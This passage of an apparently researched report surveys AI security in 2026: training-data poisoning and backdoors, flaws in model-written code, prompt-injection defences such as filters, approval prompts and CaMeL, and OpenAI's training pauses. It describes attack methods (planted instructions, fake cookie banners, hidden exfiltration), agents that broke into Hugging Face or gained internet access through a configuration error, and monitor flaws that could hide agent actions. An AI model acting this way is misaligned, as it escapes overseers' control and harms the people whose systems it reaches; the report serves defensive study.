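It is uncertain how far this result extends. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 127 times as many as the largest model in these experiments was trained on. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up little more than a hundred-millionth of the training text, but nobody can infer from models of up to 13 billion parameters that 250 would be enough. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might take more examples. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not measure how many would have survived a developer's filters. Further training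 on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching attack, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### Two opposed theories

Theory does not settle the matter either, because there are arguments in both directions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that malicious training data are harder to filter out when a model has more parameters. They add that a general-purpose model needs very varied training data, usually from the open web. Private or malicious material is harder to recognise when the honest data around it are more varied.

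The poisoning experiments neither confirm nor refute this argument, which is about how well a defender can filter out suspicious data, because Souly and colleagues did not test a filter. They found that the same number of documents worked at every model size. If parameter count directly affected vulnerability, fewer documents might have been enough to poison larger models. But they tested only three quantities, so they could have missed a moderate difference in the number needed, somewhere between 100 and 250.

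The argument also depends on how much data each contributor supplies. If each contributor supplied ten times as many examples whenever models became ten times larger, the average error of honest contributors would stay the same, and poisoners would be no harder to detect. The concern therefore doesn't follow from model size alone, but it remains because, in practice, developers get much of their additional text from additional sources.

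Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue the opposite. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. An attacker alters the task so that it differs from what the model should expect. Let ρ now stand for the size of this change, *h* for the width of an attention head (one of the parallel units in the attention part of a layer), *d* for the number of input variables and *N* for the number of examples in the prompt. They prove that the worst-case error is at most

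usual error + *C*₁ρ√(*d*/*h*) + *C*₂ρ²/√*N* + a small remainder

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ do not depend on ρ, *h* or *N*. A larger *h* shrinks the second term, so the model can tolerate a larger change before its error exceeds a given limit. The tolerable change grows at least as fast as the square root of *h*, so a model with heads four times as wide can tolerate a change at least twice as large.

The title overstates the proof, which covers only a model with a single layer and a simplified form of attention that solves linear regression problems. The proof also concerns the width of an attention head, not the parameter count. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all have heads of width 128, so the theorem predicts no difference between them. Zhang and colleagues also count layers to explain differences among such models, but this is a conjecture.

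They tested the idea on 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. For each model, they recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which it still answered at least 70 percent of questions correctly. With eight examples in the prompt, this share rose from 44 percent for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to 51 percent with 1.5 billion and 59 percent with 3 billion. With four examples, however, the share was 60 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 57 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. In another family, a model with 590 million parameters tolerated more wrong labels than one with 1.3 billion.

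Zhang and colleagues describe a test that flips at most half of the labels, so it is unclear how they obtained shares above 50 percent. Such shares are also odd because if most of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong, a model that learns from the examples should start giving wrong answers. A model that keeps answering correctly is probably relying on its earlier training, which is useful but is not the kind of learning the theorem describes.

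The measure also mixes robustness with ability. A model that answers fewer than 70 percent of the questions correctly without an attack gets a score near zero, regardless of the attack. Across the 21 models, the correlation between this score and accuracy without an attack was 0.90, so much of the apparent gain in safety may be a gain in ability.

The two theories can both be right, because one is about hiding malicious data in a training set and the other is about misleading examples in a prompt. Neither covers an agent that obeys an instruction in a stranger's email. The available evidence on that attack is experimental, and the pairs of models that come closest to isolating the effect of size give conflicting results.

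## Checking whether newer models write more secure code

A model can weaken a system without anyone attacking the model. When a programmer publishes model-written code, any security flaw in it gives attackers a way into the program. Newer models write secure code more often than older ones, but they also write much more code, so the number of flaws can rise even as the share of flawed programs falls.

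### The functionality-security gap

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be unsafe. For example, a function that unpacks uploaded archives may work correctly on ordinary files but let a specially made archive overwrite other files on the server. A tester who checks only whether it unpacks ordinary files correctly would approve it.

To measure this problem, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced the functionality-security gap:

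gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

Suppose an older model and a newer one each write 100 programs. The older model writes 70 that work, 45 of which are also secure. The newer model writes 90 that work, 65 of which are also secure. The share that works and the share that is also secure have both risen by 20 points, so the gap between them is still 25 points.

The unchanged gap means that 25 of every 100 requests still produce a program that works but is insecure. But the share of working programs that are insecure has fallen from 36 percent (25 of 70) to 28 percent (25 of 90). The gap can also make a bad model look good, because a model that never writes a working program has a gap of zero.

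### Seven families over three releases

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran the largest study of how the gap changes. They tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases from each and smaller "compact" versions where the developer offered them. One of the growth trends above comes from their list of open-weight flagships.

The models wrote functions for 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of security weakness. Each prompt described what the function should do without mentioning security. One set of tests checked whether the function worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit the weakness. With 100 attempts per task, the 32 models produced 380,800 programs, although the results for four older models came from an earlier study.

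In every family, the newest flagship wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the first flagship did. No family closed the gap, which among the newest flagships ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table shows how many points the gap changed after the first release. For the last column, the model had 50 attempts at each task, and the gap is the share of tasks for which it found a working solution but no secure one. Changes marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

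| Family | Total parameters at each release (billions) | Middle release | Newest release | Newest release, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | −20.5 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | 671, 671, 1,600 | −1.1 (n.s.) | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | 230, 230, 428 | +1.0 (n.s.) | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 235, 480, 397 | +0.5 (n.s.) | −5.0 | −3.3 (n.s.) |
| Z.ai | 355, 355, 744 | −1.4 (n.s.) | −4.6 | −7.7 |
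| Kimi (Moonshot) | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | +0.5 (n.s.) | −3.7 | n.s. |
| Google | Undisclosed | −6.5 | −2.7 (n.s.) | −10.7 |

The gap for OpenAI's models fell from 30 points for GPT-4o to about 10 for GPT-5, then stopped narrowing. Google's models resemble the worked example. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap hardly moved, but the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44 to 30 percent. The share of all programs that worked rose from 69 to 94 percent, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38 to 66 percent. That was the largest gain in secure output of any family, though the gap alone doesn't show it.

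The improvements may be exaggerated, because the tasks are older than most of the models and could have been in their training data. However, memorisation cannot explain the weaknesses that persisted.

### Weaknesses that persist and return

Nearly every model failed to prevent log injection. Many programs record events in a log, one per line. If a program copies a user's message into the log unchanged, an attacker can put a line break in the message and add a fake entry below it. Removing line breaks prevents this, but working programs from every model family almost always omitted that step. The models did almost as badly on a similar weakness in web response headers. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against this second weakness, but OpenAI's newest models lost part of that gain.

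Some newer models had weaknesses that earlier models had mostly avoided. In these tests, GPT-4o's working programs never read past the end of a block of memory, but those from OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code in which a number could overflow the space reserved for it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any other new model.

In one case, the researchers found the cause of a flaw by reading the code. For a search task, older models had written code that looked for the exact text the user typed. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the text as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This extra feature created the flaw, because some patterns take so long to match that an attacker can tie up the computer by submitting one.

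These findings about individual weaknesses are less certain than the overall gap, because several depend on only one or two tasks. They still give developers a reason to repeat their security checks every time they change models. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined most closely.

The programming language also mattered. When a task involved checking a digital signature, 73 percent of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4 percent in Python. The Python library does not run until the programmer specifies which signature method to accept, so the models specified one. Library designers can therefore prevent some flaws regardless of which model writes the code.

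### "Smarter, but not safer"

Cannavale and colleagues used the same 119 tasks and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, drew ten programs per task, and measured whether at least one of the ten succeeded. The final gaps were 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama. They concluded that closed models had made marginal progress and open-weight models had made none.

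"Marginal", which refers to a narrowing of about 5 points, is hard to reconcile with their own figures. GPT and Claude each narrowed the gap by roughly that much in their first update. Over all four versions, the gap narrowed by 12.9 points for Claude and 21.6 for GPT, about two-thirds of GPT's original gap. On single attempts, their GPT results show a fall from 36 to 14 points, which closely matches the fall from 30 to 13 found by Santos de Moura and colleagues.

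The studies disagree mainly about open-weight models. Llama was the only open-weight family that Cannavale and colleagues tested, and its gap did not change significantly. The latest version they tested was from early 2025, and they chose a smaller variant partly because their hardware was limited. In the newer study, all five open-weight families narrowed the gap on single attempts, but only with their releases from February to June 2026, so a study that ended in 2025 would not have shown the change.

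The same timing may explain other pessimistic reports. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. In October 2025, Veracode (2025), which sells code-security tools, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models had improved markedly on its own 80 tasks, while most other developers' models had stagnated. This fits the table, where OpenAI made its large gain with GPT-5 and the open-weight developers improved later.

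The two studies also use "safer" differently. Santos de Moura and colleagues call a model safer if more of its programs are both working and secure. Cannavale and colleagues look at whether security is catching up with functionality. A model that improves equally in functionality and security is safer only in the first sense.

### What the disclosed sizes show

Neither study was designed to test the effect of size, but the disclosed parameter counts allow a rough check. Kimi's gap narrowed by 3.7 points over three releases while its size stayed at a trillion parameters, so a model family can improve without growing. DeepSeek's gap narrowed more, by 9.4 points, as it grew from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, which might suggest that growth helps.

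But DeepSeek's three releases span 16 months, while Kimi's span only seven. The gap narrowed at nearly the same rate for both, by about 0.6 points per month for DeepSeek and 0.5 for Kimi.

The other families help a little to separate the effect of growth from that of timing. From the middle to the newest release, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax each roughly doubled the size of their flagship, and their gaps narrowed by 6.0 points on average. Kimi stayed the same size and Qwen shrank, yet their gaps still narrowed by 4.9 points on average. In the previous step, Qwen doubled in size and the other four did not grow, and none of the five gaps changed significantly. The gap therefore seems to depend more on when a model came out than on how much it had grown.

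Five families are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size. The releases also differed in ways other than size. Qwen's middle flagship was specialised for programming and did not reason before answering, unlike the models before and after it, and the newest Kimi model was also specialised for programming. Training data changed with each release, and no developer published two models that differed only in size. With 50 attempts, DeepSeek's gap narrowed by 11.4 points between two models of equal size, which Santos de Moura and colleagues cite as evidence that the gap does not depend on size alone.

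Comparing flagship and compact models of the same generation removes most of the difference in timing. In 13 of 22 comparisons, the gaps did not differ significantly, and in eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap. On single attempts, Qwen's compact models of about 30 billion parameters had gaps similar to those of flagships 8 to 16 times their size. DeepSeek's compact V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and wrote working code almost as often as V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider. Size may therefore help in some families, but developers may also train their compact models differently.

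Models often seem to know how to write secure code but fail to do so unless asked. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six commercial models and found that asking for secure code substantially raised the share of safe programs. First identifying the specific weakness to avoid raised that share further for every combination of model and programming language. A company can change its prompts in this way without waiting for a larger model.

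### A lower flaw rate with more code

The number of flaws depends on how much code there is as well as how good it is:

number of flaws = lines of code × flaws per line

Developers report that AI writes a rapidly growing share of their code. AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's figure at about 30 percent in April 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May 2026 above 80 percent, up from low single digits before February 2025.

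These companies sell AI coding tools, and they may not all count AI-written code the same way. Fortune (2026) reports a lower, independent estimate from a study in the journal *Science*, which attributed to AI about 29 percent of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

If people and models make equally many mistakes per line, a larger share of AI-written code does not mean more flaws. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, wrote that experts no longer knew whether human-written or AI-written code was safer. Anthropic considers Claude's code about as good as its engineers' code, but this is a company's view of its own product and covers much more than security.

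Even if the two are equally good, writing more code adds more flaws. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose a team used to merge 100,000 lines a year with 5 flaws per 10,000 lines, or 50 flaws a year. If it now merges eight times as much code at half the flaw rate, it adds 200 flaws a year. To stay at 50, it would have to cut the original rate by seven-eighths.

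OpenAI's gap shrank by a factor of about 2.3 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, far less than the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. The two figures come from different companies, though, and benchmark tasks chosen for their security risks are not typical code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of flaws depends more on the amount of code than on its usefulness. Some of the extra code is internal tools and clean-up work, which may add few openings for outside attackers.

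Review removes some flaws before release. Google has people review its AI-written code, and Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. At that rate, about 133 of the 200 flaws in the example would remain. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if models write code faster than people can read it.

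Studies of published code confirm that flaws reach real projects, but they do not measure the total number of flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, in which 12.1 percent had at least one detectable weakness and Python had the highest rates. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 AI-written changes across 1,643 projects. These patterns made up only 4.7 percent of the problems it detected, most of which concerned style and maintainability.

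Many such flaws will never lead to a break-in, because a flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can get malicious data to the faulty code. Aitel and Geer describe this as the difference between a hazard and a risk. But AI-written flaws may be easier to exploit in bulk. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which examined the top 1,000 projects on GitHub, found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects. An attacker who works out how to exploit one may be able to use the same method on the others.

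## Choosing between security and usefulness in deployment

Most companies that use a language model cannot retrain it, so they control security risk mainly with safeguards around it. They can filter what the model reads or does, restrict its tools, require a person to approve its actions, or keep outsiders' text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. They can also choose a model whose developer trained it to resist attacks. Each of these defences can reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system completes, by anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

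*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. It built on AgentDojo, a common test in which an agent handles payments, messages and travel bookings while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The comparison used both the usual fixed attack texts and attacks that a language model rewrote over six rounds, guided only by whether earlier versions had worked.

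### Filters

Many filters scan incoming text and remove or flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. One such classifier, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time. It also removed harmless text that the agent needed. PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, reduced utility by a quarter to a half on every model, even without an attack.

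A filter can instead check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a filter, called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick, deliberately strict check of each risky action, followed by a slower check of anything the quick one flags. Both checks receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so text on a malicious web page cannot reach the filter directly, and the agent cannot argue for an action's approval.

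| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If an agent takes 200 harmless actions, the quick check alone would block about 17 of them. Using both checks would reduce that to about one, but the filter would miss more dangerous actions. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

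Users soon notice a filter that is too strict, because it interrupts their work. A missed attack triggers no alert, so operators have to run test attacks to learn how often the filter misses them.

### Training the model to resist

Training a model to resist attacks requires no extra software around it, but the model may not resist them in unfamiliar kinds of work. Meta SecAlign, the retrained version of Llama, completed about 80 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack. On the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), it completed 53.4 percent, and attacks succeeded more than four times as often, up from 1.9 percent. GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks in both tests, so the newer tasks are probably not much harder in themselves.

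Putting warnings in the prompt instead takes fewer resources. Nguyen and colleagues found that this greatly reduced attack success, but the models also lost utility, some much more than others.

A company can also compare finished models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic reviewer switched on, the rates were zero and 5.8 percent, respectively. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models it tested, so a determined attacker could succeed more often in every case.

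### Fixed permissions

Permissions limit an agent's actions regardless of what it reads. For example, an agent that only has to summarise invoices can be allowed to read files but not to make payments. Progent, which derives these permissions from the user's request, reduced utility by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' tests. On GPT-4o mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Progent and 52.4 percent without a defence.

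A rule about which tools an agent may use does not control how it uses them. An agent allowed to pay a bill could send the money to an attacker's account. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a file assistant that can only find and move files. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

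Permissions that are too narrow cause visible failures, and users often respond by widening them. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic. Many of those rules allowed practically any command.

### Human approval

A human reviewer can stop harmful actions that nobody thought to write a rule against, but only if they read the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless.

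To test how carefully people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. But most testers missed the danger even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

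Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than in their jobs. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the test results, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

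People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single commands. The comparison isn't exact, because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it supports asking for approval less often and about more at a time.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a well-hidden attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked email assistant could hide confidential data in a message as invisible characters. A hijacked coding agent could refer in its code to a malicious software package, which the programmer might then install.

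A company can check its own records for signs of approval fatigue, such as an approval rate near 100 percent and decisions made within a second or two. It can also insert fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many its staff reject.

### Six designs that isolate untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that work towards this goal. In exchange, the agent can no longer attempt every kind of task.

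| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through documents, since the model reads none |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any data | Change the text of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
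| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query or summary that remains |

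How much usefulness a secure design sacrifices depends on the job. An email assistant rarely needs to read incoming mail to decide which steps to take, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it would lose little by planning those steps beforehand. A coding agent would lose more. In the safest design they consider, it sees outside code only as a strictly formatted description in which, for example, function names are limited to 30 characters. It would lose the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. These are expert judgements about ten case studies, not measurements.

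### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a working version of the code-then-execute design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the quarterly report to the address in Bob's last email.

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the user's data. It writes a short program that finds Bob's last email, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it.
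2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so if the email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the model has no means of doing so. At worst, it returns a wrong address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Here, the address carries a tag showing that it came from an email, and the report carries a list of permitted readers.
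5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the action, its inputs and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". If the email tricked the second model into returning an attacker's address, the interpreter refuses to send the report, because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

Keeping an email away from the planning model prevents its text from changing which actions the model chooses. Protecting the data still depends on policies that someone has to write correctly. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the system sends an email to an address taken from untrusted text. The interpreter has tagged the address as untrusted, but the policy allows the email because it checks only the subject and body.

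CaMeL makes an agent less useful because the planning model has to write its program before it reads any data. The model needs each tool's output format in advance. It also cannot plan for a request such as "do everything on the to-do list at this web address", because the actions are in the untrusted text.

### How much CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL reduced utility only modestly in the first evaluations on AgentDojo, but they found a larger loss in their own tests. They gave five models 112 professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

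This suggests that the loss of usefulness shrinks as models get better at planning. With only 112 tasks, however, each completion rate is uncertain by up to about 9 percentage points in either direction. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies on data, so their figures don't reflect the protection those policies give or any legitimate actions the policies would have blocked.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower completion rate for CaMeL. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and the paper's own system each completed 59. The researchers who ran this comparison had built a competing system, and they had to adapt CaMeL to fit their test. Small differences in setup can matter a great deal, since Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding a full description of each tool's output.

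Ma and colleagues also tested CaMeL and found it the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences.

The design is hardest to apply when an agent has to look at a screen before each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The planning model had to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other events it could not see. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Large commercial models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance, although some small open models improved.

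Foerster and colleagues also found a way around the protection. An attacker can put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, and the agent clicks on it because the program includes a step for closing cookie banners. The attacker steers the agent into a harmful use of an action already in the program, without adding a new one.

CaMeL can also fail when one protected agent passes work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent copied text from a database into its instructions to a notification agent. The text contained a planted instruction. The notification agent treated it as part of its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions, which reduced utility by another 3.2 points on average.

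In the researchers' attack tests, the average success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so on this test a company using that model would have given up utility for no measurable gain in security. The researchers caution that attacks adapted to the model might well succeed.

### A worked decision

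A company can compare two designs by estimating

net value = value of completed tasks − expected loss from attacks − cost of review

Suppose an office assistant receives 10,000 tasks a month, and each one it completes saves $3 of staff time. Without a defence, planted instructions would cause five harmful actions a month, each costing the company $2,000 on average.

In the first design, an ordinary agent completes 80 percent of the tasks, and an employee approves one action per task. If each approval takes 10 seconds and the employee earns $36 an hour, review costs 10 cents per task. The table assumes that such quick reviews stop 13.6 percent of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's study, and that one-minute reviews would stop 90 percent.

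The second design isolates untrusted text, as CaMeL does, and has no human review. It completes 67 percent of the tasks, a loss of 13 points, close to what Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for the strongest models. Attackers can still tamper with data, and the table is based on an assumed rate of one success every two months.

| Per month | Approval, 10 seconds | Approval, 1 minute | Isolation |
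|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,700 |
| Value of completed tasks | $24,000 | $24,000 | $20,100 |
| Successful attacks | 4.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from attacks | $8,640 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of review | $1,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Net value | $14,360 | $17,000 | $19,100 |

Isolation is the better choice here, even though it completes 1,300 fewer tasks, because careful review prevents as much harm as isolation does but costs $6,000 in staff time.

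The ranking depends on the assumptions. If each successful attack cost less than about $760, quick approval would be better than isolation. If isolation reduced completion by 21.6 points, the average across all five models, its net value would fall to $16,520, slightly below that of careful approval. Because averages can hide a rare disaster, a company that could not survive a single theft of its customer data should give that possibility more weight than an expected-cost calculation does.

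Combining the two designs would work better than using either alone. The company could try every task with the isolated design first, then pass the 3,300 failures to the ordinary agent with one-minute approvals. That would complete another 1,300 tasks, worth $3,900 in total, and add $1,980 in review costs. Even if all five attacks a month reached the ordinary agent, the expected loss would increase by $1,000, so net value would rise to about $20,000. Employees would also see a third as many requests, which should help them stay attentive.

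### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Model developers face the same choice during training, where a defence takes up computing power and time rather than reducing the number of office tasks completed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

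OpenAI described the costs and delays to its research as significant. It estimated that its new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Some Astra work met the new security standards, but a significant number of jobs had to wait until staff moved them to safer environments.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI's training environments no longer have internet access.

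During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, using previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's own configuration mistakes. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause also helped organisations outside OpenAI that use the same software.

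OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed several flaws in the monitoring, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

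### When the trade-off is unavoidable

Some defences barely reduce usefulness because they remove access the task never needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see no loss of usefulness in running a data-analysis agent's code in a sandbox, or in giving a booking assistant no more access to calendars than its user has. ROPE, a system that checks whether sensitive details such as a payee's name come from the user, reduced utility by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' tests, the same maximum loss as Progent. Some of those researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

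The trade-off is hardest to avoid when the user wants outside text to decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. When the request left the action open, 87.5 percent of the fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded, compared with 43 to 64 percent for more specific requests. Progent kept the rate at or below 11 percent for every type of task. On many open-ended tasks, however, it did so by allowing the agent only to read, which would prevent the agent from completing a to-do list that includes sending a message or paying a bill.

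Between these extremes, some of the lost usefulness comes from poor engineering or weak planning, which developers can improve. Describing tool outputs properly made CaMeL much more useful without weakening its protection, and the strongest models lost the least usefulness under it.

Commercial interest sometimes favours the safer option. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's filter stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes, though these users may already have been more productive. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its study shows how badly routine review can work.

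Competition can also work against security, because a developer that pauses alone loses time to its rivals and so has a reason to keep the pause short. OpenAI's 11-day pause is consistent with this pressure, but also with the company's explanation that it resumed once it had fixed the flaws it found.

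## Comparing the pace of capability with the pace of defence

Saying that capability is outpacing defence means little unless both rates are measured in the same unit. In 2026, AI systems seem to find software flaws faster than organisations patch them, and attackers often exploit a flaw before users can install the fix. There is little sign so far that ordinary people suffer more attacks as a result.

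### Choosing comparable rates

The largest open-weight models have doubled in size every 9 to 13 months. According to Resilient Cyber, the number of flaws submitted to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, which is a doubling every 32 months. Parameters therefore grew about three times as fast as the flaws that need patches. Claims that model sizes are outgrowing security rely on this kind of comparison, but it does not show whether security is keeping up, because adding parameters does not itself create flaws that patches must fix.

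Growth rates also depend on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test doubles every six months, but the number of networks it can break into is proportional to the square root of the score. That number then doubles every twelve months, so an analyst could make the same progress look twice as fast by reporting the score instead.

A useful comparison measures both sides in the same unit, so that their difference or ratio has a practical meaning. Howe and colleagues did this for attacks on models by comparing the attacker's computation with the defender's. For security more broadly, three such comparisons are possible.

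| Attack | Defence | Unit | What the comparison gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks a model completes | Time experts need to break its safeguards | Hours of expert work | Work gained per hour of effort |
| Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Flaws per month | Growth of the backlog |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Time to install a patch | Days | Days of exposure |

### Task length and safeguards

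The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skill by time horizon, as METR does for programming, but mainly at an 80 percent chance of success rather than 50 percent. It timed experts on more than a third of its hacking exercises and relied on expert judgement for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly this horizon has grown for the best models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a second group, Lyptus Research, used a similar method with ten security professionals. The table also includes AISI's calculation from METR's data on programming tasks.

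| Measurement | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
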